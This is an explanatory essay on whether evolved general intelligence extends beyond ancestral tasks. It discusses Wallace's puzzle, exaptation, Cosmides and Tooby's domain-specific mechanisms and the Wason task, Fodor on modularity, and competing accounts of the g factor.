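# Whether general intelligence extends beyond the ancestral tasks it was shaped for

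## Wallace's puzzle and the terms of the question

General intelligence is the ability to learn about and solve many kinds of problems. In humans it evolved among foragers, who hunted, gathered, made tools and lived in small groups, and natural selection shaped it to solve the problems of that life. Their descendants now do mathematics, physics and law, which no forager ever did, though some researchers deny that human intelligence is general at all. How far an ability shaped by one set of tasks carries over to others is a question for evolutionary biology, psychology and machine learning. In machine learning, engineers train a neural network (a program that learns from examples by adjusting a large set of numbers) on one body of material and then use it on another.

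Alfred Russel Wallace, the British naturalist who discovered natural selection independently of Charles Darwin, found this so strange that in 1870 he rejected natural selection as a full explanation of the human mind.

### Wallace's argument

The essay in which Wallace set out the case, *The Limits of Natural Selection as Applied to Man*, is the last chapter of a book that otherwise defends natural selection. Without the Victorian rhetoric it runs roughly like this:

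1. Natural selection gives a species a trait only to the degree that the trait is useful at the time. It cannot prepare for later needs.
2. Brain size is one of the best measures of mental power.
3. Foragers, living and prehistoric, have brains nearly as large as those of educated Europeans and far larger than those of apes.
4. A forager's life calls for hardly more thought than an animal's, and for no abstract thought.
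5. So natural selection alone cannot have produced the forager's brain.

Wallace put the brain sizes of apes, "savages" and "civilized" people in the ratio 10 to 26 to 32. To compare mental power, he used the Cambridge mathematics examination, in which the best students often earned more than thirty times the marks of those at the bottom of the honours list. He thought the gap between a good mathematician and people who, he believed, counted only to three or five was more than a thousand to one, yet their brains differed in size by perhaps a sixth. Wallace argued that selection should have given the forager a brain "a little superior to that of an ape", but that the forager's actual brain was "very little inferior to that of a philosopher".

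The surplus was also exactly what law, science and chess would later require, which looked to Wallace like foresight. He concluded that, just as a breeder shapes a dray horse for a purpose the horse knows nothing about, "a superior intelligence has guided the development of man in a definite direction". He admitted that it was awkward to need an intelligence from outside the known laws of nature, but he rightly insisted that the puzzle would remain even if his explanation was wrong.

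Wallace had thought differently in 1864, when he argued that intelligence would have benefited human communities from its first appearance, so that selection would have favoured it. He told Darwin in a letter of 18 April 1869 that he had changed his mind solely because of "remarkable phenomena" he had tested for himself, meaning those of spiritualism. That is a poor reason to adopt a view, but it does not weaken his later argument.

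Wallace first aired the idea in a magazine article in 1869. Darwin wrote to him on 14 April of that year, "I differ grievously from you", adding that he saw no need for any additional cause. "I groan over Man", he wrote the following January. He replied publicly in *The Descent of Man* (1871), partly on factual grounds. People living in what Darwin called the rudest state make weapons, traps and rafts, and they use fire to soften stringy roots and take the poison out of others. He attributed all this to observation, memory, curiosity, imagination and reason, so intellect had been useful from early on. He suggested that powers with no such obvious use, such as abstraction and self-consciousness, may be "incidental results" of other advanced faculties, which themselves came mainly from long use of a highly developed language.

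### The premise that fails

Several of Wallace's premises were shaky. Anthropologists have long abandoned the ranking of peoples he took for granted, and he warned that some of his skull averages rested on few specimens. Foragers also think much harder than he supposed. In *The Cognitive Niche*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2010) quotes an account of Yanomamö men in the Amazon hunting armadillos, which live in burrows many yards long. The hunters find an active burrow by the cloud of insects at its mouth, smoke it, seal the other exits and listen at the ground for movement. Once, after digging had failed several times, a man knotted the end of a vine, fed it down the hole and twirled it so that the others could hear where the knot had stopped. They dug there and found the animal.

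Better facts about foragers solve only part of Wallace's puzzle. A forager who can locate an armadillo underground has no use for differential equations, yet his grandchildren can learn them.

Modern biologists reject the premise that selection never supplies more than an organism presently needs. Chauncey Wright, an American philosopher, attacked it in the year the essay appeared. In *Limits of Natural Selection*, he distinguished a brain that can do more than its owner needs from a brain that is larger than its owner needs. The extra abilities might be "only incidental to the powers which are directly serviceable". Wright suspected that language alone could account for the brain's size, since even slight proficiency in it might take more brain power than the greatest skill at anything else. Abstract reasoning would then be one more step in the same direction.

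Selection works on whole organisms, through the number of offspring they leave, and an organism's traits come in bundles. Suppose a heritable change improves memory and spreads because its bearers are better at recalling where water lies in a dry season. If the improvement is broad, it also helps with genealogies, verse and the multiplication table. Selection doesn't remove these extra benefits, because they require no tissue beyond what is already useful for finding water. Wallace was partly right, since useless tissue would be hard to explain. Pinker counts the energy brains burn and the difficulty of giving birth to a large head among their disadvantages. But useful tissue can also have useless applications without adding to these disadvantages.

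More than a century later, the palaeontologists Stephen Jay Gould and Elisabeth Vrba returned to Wallace's puzzle in *Exaptation* (1982). They credited Darwin with seeing the fallacy: selection built the brain for some complex set of functions, but a structure that intricate can also work in an unlimited number of other ways. In *The Pattern of Life's History*, Gould compared the brain to an enormously complex computer and argued that most of the ways it works need not be direct results of selection.

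This defeats Wallace's conclusion, but it explains little about human ability because it would fit any surplus whatever. Heat is also a by-product of the brain, and it is useless for geometry, so we still need to explain why the brain's incidental powers include proof and calculation, and why they work so well. The comparison with a computer does not help much, since engineers designed computers to run many programs, whereas nobody designed the brain to do algebra. A more specific explanation is needed, such as Pinker's proposal that people reuse their faculties for physical and social problems to think about abstract subjects.

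### Terms for traits and terms for learners

Gould and Vrba wanted terms that separate a trait's history from its present use. An adaptation, in their sense, is a trait that natural selection built for the job it now does. Lysozyme, an enzyme in nasal mucus, is an adaptation for killing bacteria. A by-product is a trait that selection did not favour in itself but that accompanies one it did favour. Bone, for example, is white because of the minerals that make it hard, and the whiteness has no function. An exaptation is a trait with a present use that selection did not build it for, whether or not selection built it for something else. The black heron of Africa spreads its wings over shallow water like an umbrella and fishes in the shade. The wings evolved for flying, so as a sunshade they are an exaptation.

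By-products can become exaptations too. The open seams between a young mammal's skull bones help it through the birth canal, but they don't seem to have evolved for that purpose. Darwin noticed that young birds and reptiles, which hatch from eggs, have the same seams.

Why Evolution Is True's *Why exaptation is an unnecessary term in the science of form* (2015), a post on a biology website, argues that changes of function are simply part of how adaptation proceeds, and that a new term for them only confuses matters. Its example is penguins, whose wings selection has reshaped for swimming. Gould and Vrba had already allowed for such reshaping, which they called secondary adaptation, so the disagreement over penguins is mostly about labels. The distinction between exaptation and adaptation is more useful for mathematics. Written mathematics is a few thousand years old, and until recently few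 people learned any, so selection has had little opportunity to adapt brains to it. The abilities people use for algebra were therefore almost certainly there for some other reason.

Calling algebra an exaptation explains where the ability came from but not how it works. To describe how mental abilities work, psychologists distinguish mechanisms by the content they handle. A domain-specific mechanism is a mental process that handles one kind of content. A process that recognises faces but can't help with handwriting would be an example. A domain-general mechanism handles many kinds. Working memory, for example, can hold a telephone number, a chess position or the names of people one has just met. Either type of mechanism could be an adaptation, and people could put either to new uses.

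An ancestral task is a problem, such as finding the way back to camp, that recurred often enough in a lineage's past for natural selection to act on how well individuals solved it. A learner's training distribution is the range of examples or tasks that formed it, along with how often each occurred. For a child learning to add, that might be a few hundred sums, nearly all of them under twenty. Out-of-distribution generalisation is good performance on tasks unlike those that formed the learner, as when the same child correctly adds 4,312 to 2,959.

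People's abilities come from both evolution and education, and arguments about human generality often confuse the two. Chess was not an ancestral task, but it is within a grandmaster's training distribution, because the grandmaster has played and studied thousands of games. The grandmaster's skill is therefore good evidence that evolved learning abilities extend beyond ancestral tasks, but no evidence that the grandmaster can go beyond what he has practised. A neural network has no evolutionary ancestry, so apart from what its designers build in, its training has to supply what people get from both evolution and education.

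### Whether, how, and who could have known

Wallace had observed that some birds with little song of their own learn the songs of other species in captivity and become much better singers. Wright quoted this observation against him, since nobody supposes that a higher power gave the birds this ability for use in captivity. The case also separates three questions that discussions of human intelligence tend to confuse: whether an ability extends beyond the tasks that shaped it, how it does so, and whether an observer could have predicted it. Observing the birds in captivity is enough to answer the first. Answering the second would require studying how the bird hears, remembers and practises. As for the third, someone who had watched the species in the wild for a lifetime might never have suspected the ability.

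Human ability clearly extends beyond ancestral tasks, on any ordinary description of those tasks. Wallace's evidence bore on whether it does. He proposed a guiding intelligence to explain how this came about, but he had almost no evidence about the mechanism.

It is harder to judge whether an exaptation could have been predicted. Gould and Vrba held that exaptations arise at random with respect to their later effects, but it follows only that the later use did not cause the trait. Feathers may well have evolved for warmth, yet an engineer who examined a small feathered dinosaur could still have guessed that they might one day be used for gliding. How much an observer could have foreseen depends on whether he saw only the tasks or also understood the mechanism that solved them.

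The word "can" is also ambiguous. Wallace compared the performance of mathematicians and foragers, but he inferred that the forager's brain had the capacity for mathematical work "if cultivated and developed". Wright focused on this condition, because if education is enough to bring the ability out, then what the forager has is a capacity to learn. Nobody of any descent does calculus without being taught. Performing a new task at the first attempt is different from mastering it after ten years of lessons, so a claim that intelligence "extends" to a task means little unless it specifies which is meant. Someone also had to work out each piece of mathematics before anyone could teach it, though these people had teachers for nearly everything else.

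### How new is a new task?

Whether a task counts as new depends on how one describes it. No forager ever played chess, but foragers did plan against opponents who were planning against them, in feuds and in the hunt, and chess described that way is ancient. A detailed enough description makes any task new, since no ancestor ever stalked this particular antelope across this particular hillside, while a description as broad as "getting what one wants" makes every task as old as the first animals. Anyone who chooses the description after seeing the result can therefore make human intelligence look either boundless or narrow.

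No single level of detail is uniquely correct, but useful descriptions name what a solver has to do, which shows which features of the old task a mechanism might depend on. Chess keeps the opponent and the need to look ahead. It drops hidden information, since both players see the whole board, as well as physical strength and the option to run away. A mechanism for reading an enemy's face would be little help in chess, while one for working through "if I go there, he goes here" would still be useful. Such a description is worth having if it is chosen before looking at how people perform, because their performance can then show it to be wrong.

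Wallace and Darwin differed over foragers partly because Wallace described what foragers were trying to achieve, while Darwin described how they achieved it. Wallace thought they were satisfying their appetites in the simplest way, and saw little in this that set them above a fox that buries its surplus food. Darwin pointed to methods that no fox uses, such as cooking poisonous roots to make them safe to eat.

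## Specialised faculties: the case that evolution builds dedicated problem solvers

Darwin credited foragers' traps and cooking fires to memory, imagination and reason, which are useful for nearly everything. The psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby, two founders of evolutionary psychology, thought such explanations were wrong about how natural selection works. They argued that selection rewards solutions to particular problems, so it should have filled the mind with separate mechanisms for choosing food, finding mates, learning a language, avoiding snakes and hundreds of other jobs. If they are right, mathematics and law are even harder to explain than Wallace thought, because people would have very little general reasoning ability to apply to them.

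### The argument from recurring problems

Cosmides and Tooby (1994), in *Origins of domain specificity*, start from the engineering rule that one device that does two jobs will usually do both worse than two separate devices. Vervet monkeys, for example, have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. A monkey needs to climb a tree if the predator is a leopard, look up or dive into the bushes if it is an eagle, and stand up and search the grass if it is a snake. With a single alarm for all three, it would not know which to do.

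That only shows that specialised mechanisms are often better. Cosmides and Tooby also make the stronger claim that a mind with nothing but domain-general mechanisms could not have kept our ancestors alive and breeding. Across their papers the case has three main steps:

1. What counts as success differs from one problem to the next, so no single standard can guide learning.
2. A learner with no built-in content has too many possibilities to search.
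3. Novel problems do not recur, so selection cannot have built anything to solve them.

Anyone who learns by trial and error needs a way to recognise an error. Suppose an ancestral forager somehow worked out that sex with close relatives reduced his chances of having grandchildren. He would still need to know how far to generalise. If he avoided his relatives altogether, he would stop feeding his hungry nephews, which would also be a mistake because they carry many of his genes. Cosmides and Tooby add that some of the relevant facts show up only as statistical patterns over many generations, so nobody could learn them in one lifetime.

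This argument is convincing about motives. A creature without appetites can't work out what to want by reasoning, and one appetite can't replace several different ones. The argument is much less convincing about reasoning, since a man looking for food and a man looking for a wife can use the same memory of where the river is.

The claim about search rests on what Cosmides and Tooby, in *Unraveling the Enigma of Human Intelligence* (2002), call combinatorial explosion, the speed at which alternatives multiply when nothing limits them. A forager who feels sick in the evening might remember twenty things about her day, including what she ate, whom she met and where she walked. If exactly one of them made her ill, she has 20 possible explanations. If it took two together, she has 190. If any combination might be responsible, she has 1,048,575 (2 to the power of 20, less the case where nothing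 was responsible), and remembering one more thing roughly doubles the number. Plans multiply in the same way, so with ten possible actions at each step, there are 100,000 plans of five steps and ten billion plans of ten.

In Cosmides and Tooby's account, people with nausea narrow this search with a mechanism for food aversion. It links nausea to food, mostly to recent food, and more to unfamiliar food than to familiar food. If three of the twenty things were foods, the million combinations fall to seven, and if only one of the foods was new to her, she can identify the likely cause at once. She will sometimes be wrong, as when she has caught an illness from a nephew, but she will have an answer before her next meal.

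The arithmetic is sound, but it only rules out a learner that treats every possibility as equally likely. A habit of trying single causes before combinations would cut the forager's explanations from a million to twenty, and it has nothing to do with food. Machine-learning researchers use the term inductive bias for the assumptions that lead a learner to prefer one generalisation over another that fits its data equally well. Every successful learner needs some, as the no-free-lunch theorem makes precise. The explosion doesn't show whether these assumptions have to be about food, faces and snakes, or whether assumptions about problems in general would be enough.

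The claim about novelty follows from how selection works. A gene spreads through a species only if its effects help on average, over many generations and most of the species' range. For example, !Kung San hunters in southern Africa poison their arrows with the larvae of one local species of beetle. Most of our ancestors never encountered that beetle, so selection can't have built anything specifically to exploit it. Cosmides and Tooby conclude that evolved mechanisms should work well on the problems of ancestral foragers "and not necessarily any more inclusive class".

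Advocates of specialised faculties accept that these mechanisms sometimes work on modern problems, but they regard this as a side effect and expect really good performance only where modern conditions resemble ancestral ones in the respects that matter. Colour vision, for example, works very well under the conditions that shaped it but fails to generalise out of distribution. A banana looks yellow at both noon and sunset, although the light at sunset is much redder, because the visual system corrects for the natural range of daylight. Sodium lamps fall outside that range, so in a car park lit by them, red, green and blue cars all look a muddy brown.

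### Four cards and a tattoo

If reasoning resembles colour vision, it should also work well on some subjects and badly on others. Cosmides tested this with the Wason selection task, a puzzle that the British psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1966. Four cards lie on a table, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They show A, G, 7 and 8. The rule is that if a card has an A on one side, it has a 7 on the other. Which cards must you turn over to find out whether the rule is true?

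The answer is A and 8. An A with any number except 7 on its back would break the rule, and so would an 8 with an A on its back. The 7 can't break it, because the rule allows any letter behind a 7. *Relevance theory explains the selection task* (Sperber, Cara and Girotto, 1995) reports that only about 10% of people get this right. Most choose A and 7, or A alone.

Now suppose the cards stand for four people in a bar, one drinking beer, one drinking cola, one aged 22 and one aged 16. The rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 19. Most people realise they should check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old, although this rule has the same if-then form as the earlier one.

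Students know about drinking laws, so experience might explain the difference. Cosmides (1989), in *The logic of social exchange*, controlled for this by inventing a culture in which a man who eats cassava root must have a tattoo on his face. In one version of the story, cassava root is a rationed privilege reserved for men with the tattoo. This makes the rule a social contract, an arrangement in which people must give something up or meet a requirement to receive a benefit. In another version, the rule only describes who eats what, perhaps because tattooed men live where the root is easier to get.

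Each of the first two experiments gave 24 Harvard students four puzzles. The social contract was a law in the first experiment and a private bargain between two people in the second. These are the percentages who chose the two logically correct cards:

| Type of rule | Experiment 1 (law) | Experiment 2 (bargain) |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar social contract | 75% | 71% |
| Unfamiliar description | 21% | 25% |
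| Abstract rule | 25% | 29% |
| Familiar description, about transport | 46% | 38% |

Familiarity helped somewhat, but the social contract helped much more. Cosmides found a similar pattern in earlier research. Performance improved substantially in all sixteen experiments with social contracts, but in only three of the nineteen with other everyday rules.

Cosmides ran two more experiments, again with 24 students each, to test whether social contracts just help people to think logically. She reversed the rule to "If a man has a tattoo, then he eats cassava root." The logically correct choices are now the man with a tattoo and the man who isn't eating the root. The possible cheats are still the man who is eating it and the man without a tattoo. When the contract was a law, 67% of students chose exactly these two, and when it was a bargain, 75% did. Only one of the 48 students picked the logically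 correct pair.

Cosmides inferred that people have a mechanism dedicated to social exchange, including a procedure for spotting cheaters. She had predicted such a mechanism on evolutionary grounds, since anyone who trades favours without being able to spot cheaters gives favours and gets none in return.

The experiments are good evidence that people reason differently about cheating than about letters and numbers, but weaker evidence about why. Cosmides notes that they don't test how the mechanism develops during a person's life, and Harvard students have had nineteen years to learn about cheating from experience, such as with siblings. In 1985 the psychologists Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak proposed that people learn a general scheme for reasoning about permissions of every kind. In one of their experiments, 61% of people solved a puzzle about having to satisfy "precondition P" before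 taking "action A", compared with 19% for a puzzle about letters and numbers. Cosmides objected that they had restated the permission rule in other words for participants, but not the rule about letters and numbers.

The result with the reversed rule also has a more mundane explanation. A student who has just read a story about a privilege and the requirement for it might take the reversed sentence as a clumsy way of saying that only tattooed men may eat the root. On that reading, the "illogical" choices are correct and show only an ordinary ability to work out what somebody means.

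### Cheating or relevance?

Sperber and colleagues explain the whole task in terms of that skill. They propose that people draw consequences from the rule in the order they come to mind, stop as soon as the rule seems worth stating, and choose the cards that would test those consequences. A bare rule about As and 7s brings to mind a card with both, so people turn over the A and the 7.

People should do better if something makes them think of the combination the rule excludes. Suppose a faulty machine in a medicine factory has been putting red caps on empty bottles. An engineer repairs it and says that if a bottle has a red cap, it has medicine in it. Anyone checking the repair will look at the red-capped bottles and the empty ones, which are the logically correct choices, even though the story involves no cheating.

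Sperber and colleagues predicted that most people would answer correctly on any subject, given the right rule in the right setting. They confirmed this in four experiments, none of which used rules about duties or permissions. They also cite an older finding by the psychologist Jonathan Evans that about 60% of people succeed when the rule has the form "if P, then not Q". For example, if cards with an A must not have a 7, the correct choices are the A and the 7, the two cards the rule mentions.

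People can fail the original puzzle without being hopeless at testing ideas. If the A and the 8 each have an independent 50% chance of breaking the rule, someone who turns over only the A will still be right 75% of the time about whether the rule holds. They will be wrong only when the A follows the rule and the 8 breaks it.

Cosmides and Tooby, with Laurence Fiddick, answered in 2000 that specialised mechanisms take priority. They argued that when a puzzle involves a social contract, cheater detection handles it before more general comprehension can, so success on other rules by another route is irrelevant. Sperber and Girotto (2002) rejected this in *Use or misuse of the selection task*, holding that comprehension acts first. If so, the card puzzle is a poor way to detect any mechanisms that act later.

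Cosmides, Barrett and Tooby (2010) reported a more discriminating test in *Adaptive Specializations, Social Exchange, and the Evolution of Human Intelligence*, keeping the social contract but varying the circumstances in which someone might break it. People searched for violations only when these were likely to expose someone who meant to cheat, and not when the violations were accidental, the violator gained nothing, or the situation made cheating difficult. This is strong evidence against a general scheme for permissions, under which any broken rule should matter. It is weaker evidence against the relevance account, because most people would also find a deliberate cheat worth looking for, though the ease with which that account explains results after the fact is a mild reason to doubt it. The Center for Evolutionary Psychology says in *Reasoning about Social Exchange* that its results rule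 out every alternative hypothesis it knows of, but this claim is too strong while the relevance account remains viable.

Whoever is right about cheaters, people can solve versions of the puzzle that have nothing to do with social exchange. Sperber and colleagues argue that people do this through verbal comprehension, which may itself be partly a specialised mechanism, so they do not conclude that the mind is general. Even a mechanism that only works out what people mean has to handle any subject, because people talk about everything.

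### Fodor's limit on modules

The American philosopher Jerry Fodor accepted specialised mechanisms for perception and language, but he thought they could not be the whole mind. His book *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) gave the debate its main term. An encyclopedia entry, also titled *Modularity of Mind*, lists the nine features that Fodor thought typical of a module, such as dedication to one kind of content. The most important feature here is encapsulation, which means that a module cannot use what the person knows from elsewhere. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because one ends in arrowheads and the other in arrow tails. They still look unequal after the viewer has measured them. The visual system is fast partly because it does not use most of what the viewer knows.

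Deciding what to believe is different, and Fodor compared it to science, where a fact from one field may bear on any other. Evidence from botany can bear on astronomy, for example, because researchers learn about the sun's past activity from radiocarbon in tree rings. People also judge a belief by how well it fits with everything else they believe. A mechanism with access to only one subject can do neither, so Fodor concluded that central reasoning, the part of the mind that weighs evidence and makes plans, is not modular.

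Fodor was pessimistic about ever explaining this kind of reasoning. Finding the one relevant fact among everything a person knows, without checking all of it, runs into the same combinatorial explosion. Cosmides and Tooby took this as a reason to doubt that evolution would build a general reasoner, whereas Fodor thought that people plainly do reason this way and that nobody knew how.

In a later book, *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000), he applied the same worry to cheater detection. Before such a mechanism can work, something has to recognise that a situation is a social contract. In the cassava experiments, something has to read a story about an imaginary people and work out that the root is the benefit and the tattoo is the requirement. Whatever does this must also process all the stories that aren't about contracts.

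Defenders of specialised minds often reply that they never meant Fodor's kind of module. *Modularity in Cognition*, a review of the debate, argues that critics have failed to engage with what evolutionary psychologists mean by the word, which is a mechanism specialised for some function. The correction is fair, but it weakens part of the case for specialised mechanisms, which was that they reduce the search. They can do that only by leaving some information out, so a mechanism that is free to consult anything the person knows faces the forager's million combinations again.

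### Improvising with specialised parts

Cosmides and Tooby agree that no single specialised mechanism could produce people's improvisational intelligence, their term for the ability to exploit new or temporary conditions. They contrast it with dedicated intelligence, which is good design for a fixed set of recurring problems. A tick that drops from a tree at the smell of butyric acid, which mammals give off, has dedicated intelligence. A hunter who poisons arrows with beetle larvae uses improvisational intelligence as well as dedicated intelligence.

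Their explanation starts from a bundle of mechanisms. Each is narrow, but many of them together cover a wide range, and several can work on the same situation. In their example, a man is a physical object, an animal, an agent with beliefs, a son, a possible mate, a shape and a member of a species, and different mechanisms apply under each description. All these categories are ancient, but a particular combination of them may be new, so the response to it can be new too.

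Imagination extends the range further. Someone who pictures a knife near the edge of a counter, with a toddler nearby, can activate the mechanisms for objects, bodies and minds and so foresee an accident. This works only if the mind marks the imagined injury as imagined. The mind also has to keep track of where a fact holds, since mushrooms may be safe here but poisonous three miles away. Cosmides and Tooby call the machinery for both tasks a scope syntax.

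They suspect that nobody yet has a full account of improvisational intelligence. With seven ways to classify a person, a scene with five people has 7^5, or 16,807, possible readings. Something has to pick out the useful ones, and that looks very much like Fodor's central reasoning, which is awkward for a theory of specialised faculties. The theory does make one good prediction, that improvisation should stall when the elements themselves are new. A child who meets *x* in an algebra lesson has no evolved category for it, and teachers often begin by calling it a box with an unknown number of sweets inside.

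### Old relations in new problems

The psychologist Kenneth Koenigshofer (2017), in *General Intelligence*, defends the specialists differently, by arguing that novel problems are partly familiar. Satoshi Kanazawa, an evolutionary psychologist, had proposed that general intelligence is an adaptation to novelty itself. One of his examples is lightning that sets fire to a tree near the camp, supposedly a nonrecurring problem because lightning never strikes the same place twice. Koenigshofer agrees with Cosmides and Tooby that selection can't act on novelty, but replies that very little about this fire is novel. It resembles earlier fires, lightning and fire go together, fire destroys what lies in its path, and water puts it out.

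These facts are instances of three relations: similarity, covariation (one event regularly going with another) and causation. Koenigshofer finds them in nearly every problem our ancestors faced, and writes each event as E = I + n, where I stands for the recurring relations and n for the details specific to that event. Because the relations persist over thousands of generations while the details change every time, selection can build mechanisms only for the relations. On this account, general intelligence is a collection of such mechanisms, each specialised for a relation that occurs almost everywhere.

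This resolves the apparent conflict between natural selection and general ability more simply than the bundle does. A mechanism that evolved because wounds, fires and sharp stone edges all have causes could also help people find the causes of eclipses. But this undermines most of the thesis that evolution builds only specialised mechanisms. Most people would call a mechanism domain-general if it handled cause and effect in any subject, and Koenigshofer accepts the term in the sense that these relations are universal.

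As with chess and feuds, whether the old and new problems match depends on how one describes them. Pure mathematics looks like a hard case for Koenigshofer's description, because nothing in a proof causes anything else. Koenigshofer claims in a footnote that logic derives from the same three relations, perhaps partly through language, though many steps would then separate proof by contradiction from a problem like putting out fires.

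An inborn grasp of causation also does little, on its own, to narrow down the possible causes. The forager with nausea already assumes that something made her ill. To find out what, she has to remember other evenings when she felt ill, compare what she did before each of them, and keep several possible causes in mind as she does so.

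## General capacity: g, memory and the size of the system

A forager who can remember several bad evenings and compare them could use the same memory to work out which neighbour is stealing her firewood. Perhaps people manage mathematics and law simply because they remember more, hold more in mind and learn faster than other animals, whatever the subject. Psychologists have looked for such a general capacity in two ways. Some compare people with one another, and find that those who do well on one mental test tend to do well on the rest. Others compare humans with other species. Results from one kind of comparison seldom answer questions about the other, though writers on intelligence often use them that way.

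### One factor behind many tests

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on almost any other, even when the two seem to have nothing in common. For example, people with large vocabularies tend to be good at picturing how a shape would look from another angle. The British psychologist Charles Spearman noticed these positive correlations in 1904 and proposed that a single factor, which psychologists call g, lay behind them.

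In Spearman's model, a person's score on a test has two parts:

score = (loading × g) + everything else

The loading measures how strongly the test depends on g, and "everything else" covers test-specific skills and luck. Suppose vocabulary has a loading of 0.7 and mental rotation 0.6, with all scores measured in standard deviations. Someone one standard deviation above average on g will then score, on average, 0.7 standard deviations above the mean in vocabulary and 0.6 in rotation. The remaining parts of the two scores are unrelated, so the tests correlate only through g, at 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. Squaring a loading gives the share of the variation in scores that g accounts for, which is 49% for vocabulary and 36% for rotation. Kovacs and Conway (2016) write in *Process Overlap Theory* that g usually accounts for 40% to 50% of the variation across a varied set of tests.

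Researchers calculate the tests' loadings on g from the correlations between the tests. If all these correlations are positive, it follows mathematically that researchers can extract a general factor with positive loadings. Finding g is therefore just another way of finding that the tests correlate. Kovacs and Conway (2019) call using g as a psychological explanation an "illusion of explanation".

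### The same correlations without a general ability

Godfrey Thomson, another British psychologist, showed in 1916 that g could appear even if nobody had any general ability. For example, each test might draw equally on fifty small mental processes, with a person's strength in one unrelated to their strength in another. If the vocabulary and rotation tests shared 21 of their fifty processes, their scores would correlate at 21/50, which is again 0.42.

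Thomson's account does not easily explain some effects of brain damage. An injury can ruin a person's spatial ability and spare their vocabulary, which is equally unexpected whether both depend on a large common pool or on one general ability. Kovacs and Conway therefore propose that tests share a modest number of executive processes, such as keeping a goal in mind and ignoring distractions, and that each test also needs specialised processes of its own.

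In Kovacs and Conway's model, executive processes act as a bottleneck because a person has to meet each kind of demand separately, and strength in one can't make up for weakness in another. Suppose two people each have a 30% chance of keeping track of a puzzle's instructions, but one has a 90% chance of handling the spatial part and the other has a 50% chance. The first will solve the puzzle 27% of the time and the second 15%, a gap of only 12 percentage points. If both had a 95% chance of keeping track of the instructions, the gap would be 38 points. Since differences in spatial ability affect results less when executive processes are weak, tests should correlate more strongly in groups with weaker executive processes. Kovacs and Conway use this to explain why g accounts for more of the variation in some populations than in others.

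A third explanation assumes that mental abilities start out with nothing in common. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, compare the mind to a lake. Clear lakes might also have more fish and more kinds of plant, but ecologists could explain this without a general lake factor, because the parts of a lake help one another thrive. Mental abilities may also help one another develop as a child grows up. For example, a better memory makes it easier to learn strategies, and good strategies make memory more efficient.

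Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with sixteen abilities each. Every ability grew until it levelled off, and its natural limit was set at random, independently of the others. The final levels were uncorrelated when the abilities had no effect on one another. When each ability slightly boosted all the others, the correlations were close to 0.5, and a single-factor model fitted the data well.

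Their equation shows why this happens. Once growth stops, each ability stands at its own limit plus 5% of the combined level of the other fifteen. Solving for all sixteen together makes each final level proportional to

(its own limit) + 0.2 × (the sum of all sixteen limits)

A person's abilities all share the second term, so they tend to be high or low together. But that term is only the sum of sixteen independent random values, so one simulated person may score well because of an excellent memory and another because of a gift for language.

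Some evidence suggests that real abilities help one another in this way. Kievit and colleagues (2017), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence*, studied 785 people aged 14 to 25 and tested 566 of them twice, about a year and a half apart. Those who began with better vocabularies improved more at reasoning with visual patterns, and those who began with better reasoning gained more vocabulary. Kievit, Hofman and Nation (2019), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children*, found the same pattern in 227 children aged six to eight. Both studies were observational, so a good school or a bookish family might explain some of the pattern.

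The correlations aren't enough to choose between these explanations, because in some cases a model of mutual help and a model with one factor imply exactly the same correlations. But the choice matters for whether abilities extend to new tasks. If g is a single mechanism, people could apply it to anything. If abilities only help one another to grow, each may remain as narrow as Cosmides and Tooby suppose. On Kovacs and Conway's account, a few processes are domain-general, but none of them alone amounts to general intelligence.

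### Keeping the goal in mind

The best candidates for such processes come from research on working memory. *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) reports an average correlation of 0.72 between working memory and g, which is very high for psychology.

The British neuroscientist John Duncan had participants watch two streams of letters and digits on a screen and read aloud the letters from one side. Near the end of each round, a plus sign meant they should watch the right-hand stream from then on, and a minus sign meant the left. Some people ignored the sign, although they could repeat the rule both before and after the test. Almost everyone more than one standard deviation below average in fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) made this mistake, and almost no one above average did. In later experiments, people made it more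 often when the instructions contained more rules, even when the task itself was no more demanding.

Duncan and others have linked this kind of control to the multiple-demand network, a set of areas in the frontal and parietal lobes that become active during many kinds of difficult tasks. Brain activity alone does not show that a task depends on an area. In *Fluid intelligence loss linked to restricted region of damage within frontal and parietal cortex* (2010), Alexandra Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues therefore examined 80 patients with localised brain damage. Patients with more damage within the network had lost more fluid intelligence, while damage elsewhere did not predict a loss.

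Kovacs and Conway wrote in 2016 that there seemed to be "no place in the brain for general intelligence". They are right that it doesn't depend on one area alone, since injuries can affect verbal and spatial abilities separately. But a network that people need for many kinds of unfamiliar problems is a domain-general mechanism, even if it consists of several processes. Such a network is hard to reconcile with a mind made up entirely of specialized mechanisms.

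### Was g an adaptation to novelty?

In *General Intelligence as a Domain-Specific Adaptation* (2004), Satoshi Kanazawa proposed that general intelligence is one more specialised mechanism, in this case for dealing with novel problems. He argued that it seems so important today because modern life consists largely of things our ancestors never encountered. If he is right, intelligent people should have an advantage with novel problems but not with ancient ones.

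Scott Barry Kaufman, Colin DeYoung and colleagues tested this in *General intelligence predicts reasoning ability even for evolutionarily familiar content* (2011). They gave 112 people 70 versions of Wason's card puzzle. Some rules concerned social exchange, some concerned precautions against danger, and others were arbitrary. As in earlier studies, people solved the first two kinds more often and more quickly. But people who did well on one kind tended to do well on the others, and a single factor for accuracy across all three correlated with g. How fast people reached correct answers did not correlate with g.

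This is evidence against Kanazawa, since social exchange is among the oldest problems people have faced. It also makes it less likely that Cosmides's results come from an isolated mechanism. People may well have a special ability to spot cheats, but solving these puzzles also takes an ability that helps with arbitrary rules. Kanazawa could reply that any written puzzle on a computer is novel, whatever it is about. That would save the hypothesis but make it almost impossible to test on modern people.

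Denny Borsboom and Conor Dolan pointed out a more basic problem with the hypothesis in *Why g is not an adaptation* (2006). Members of a species share an adaptation such as the eye, whereas g summarises how they differ. Kovacs and Conway illustrate this with the last survivor of a meteor strike, who would still have mental abilities but not g, because there would be nobody left to differ from. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (2021) likewise describes g as a feature of a population sample, not a measure of how general any individual is.

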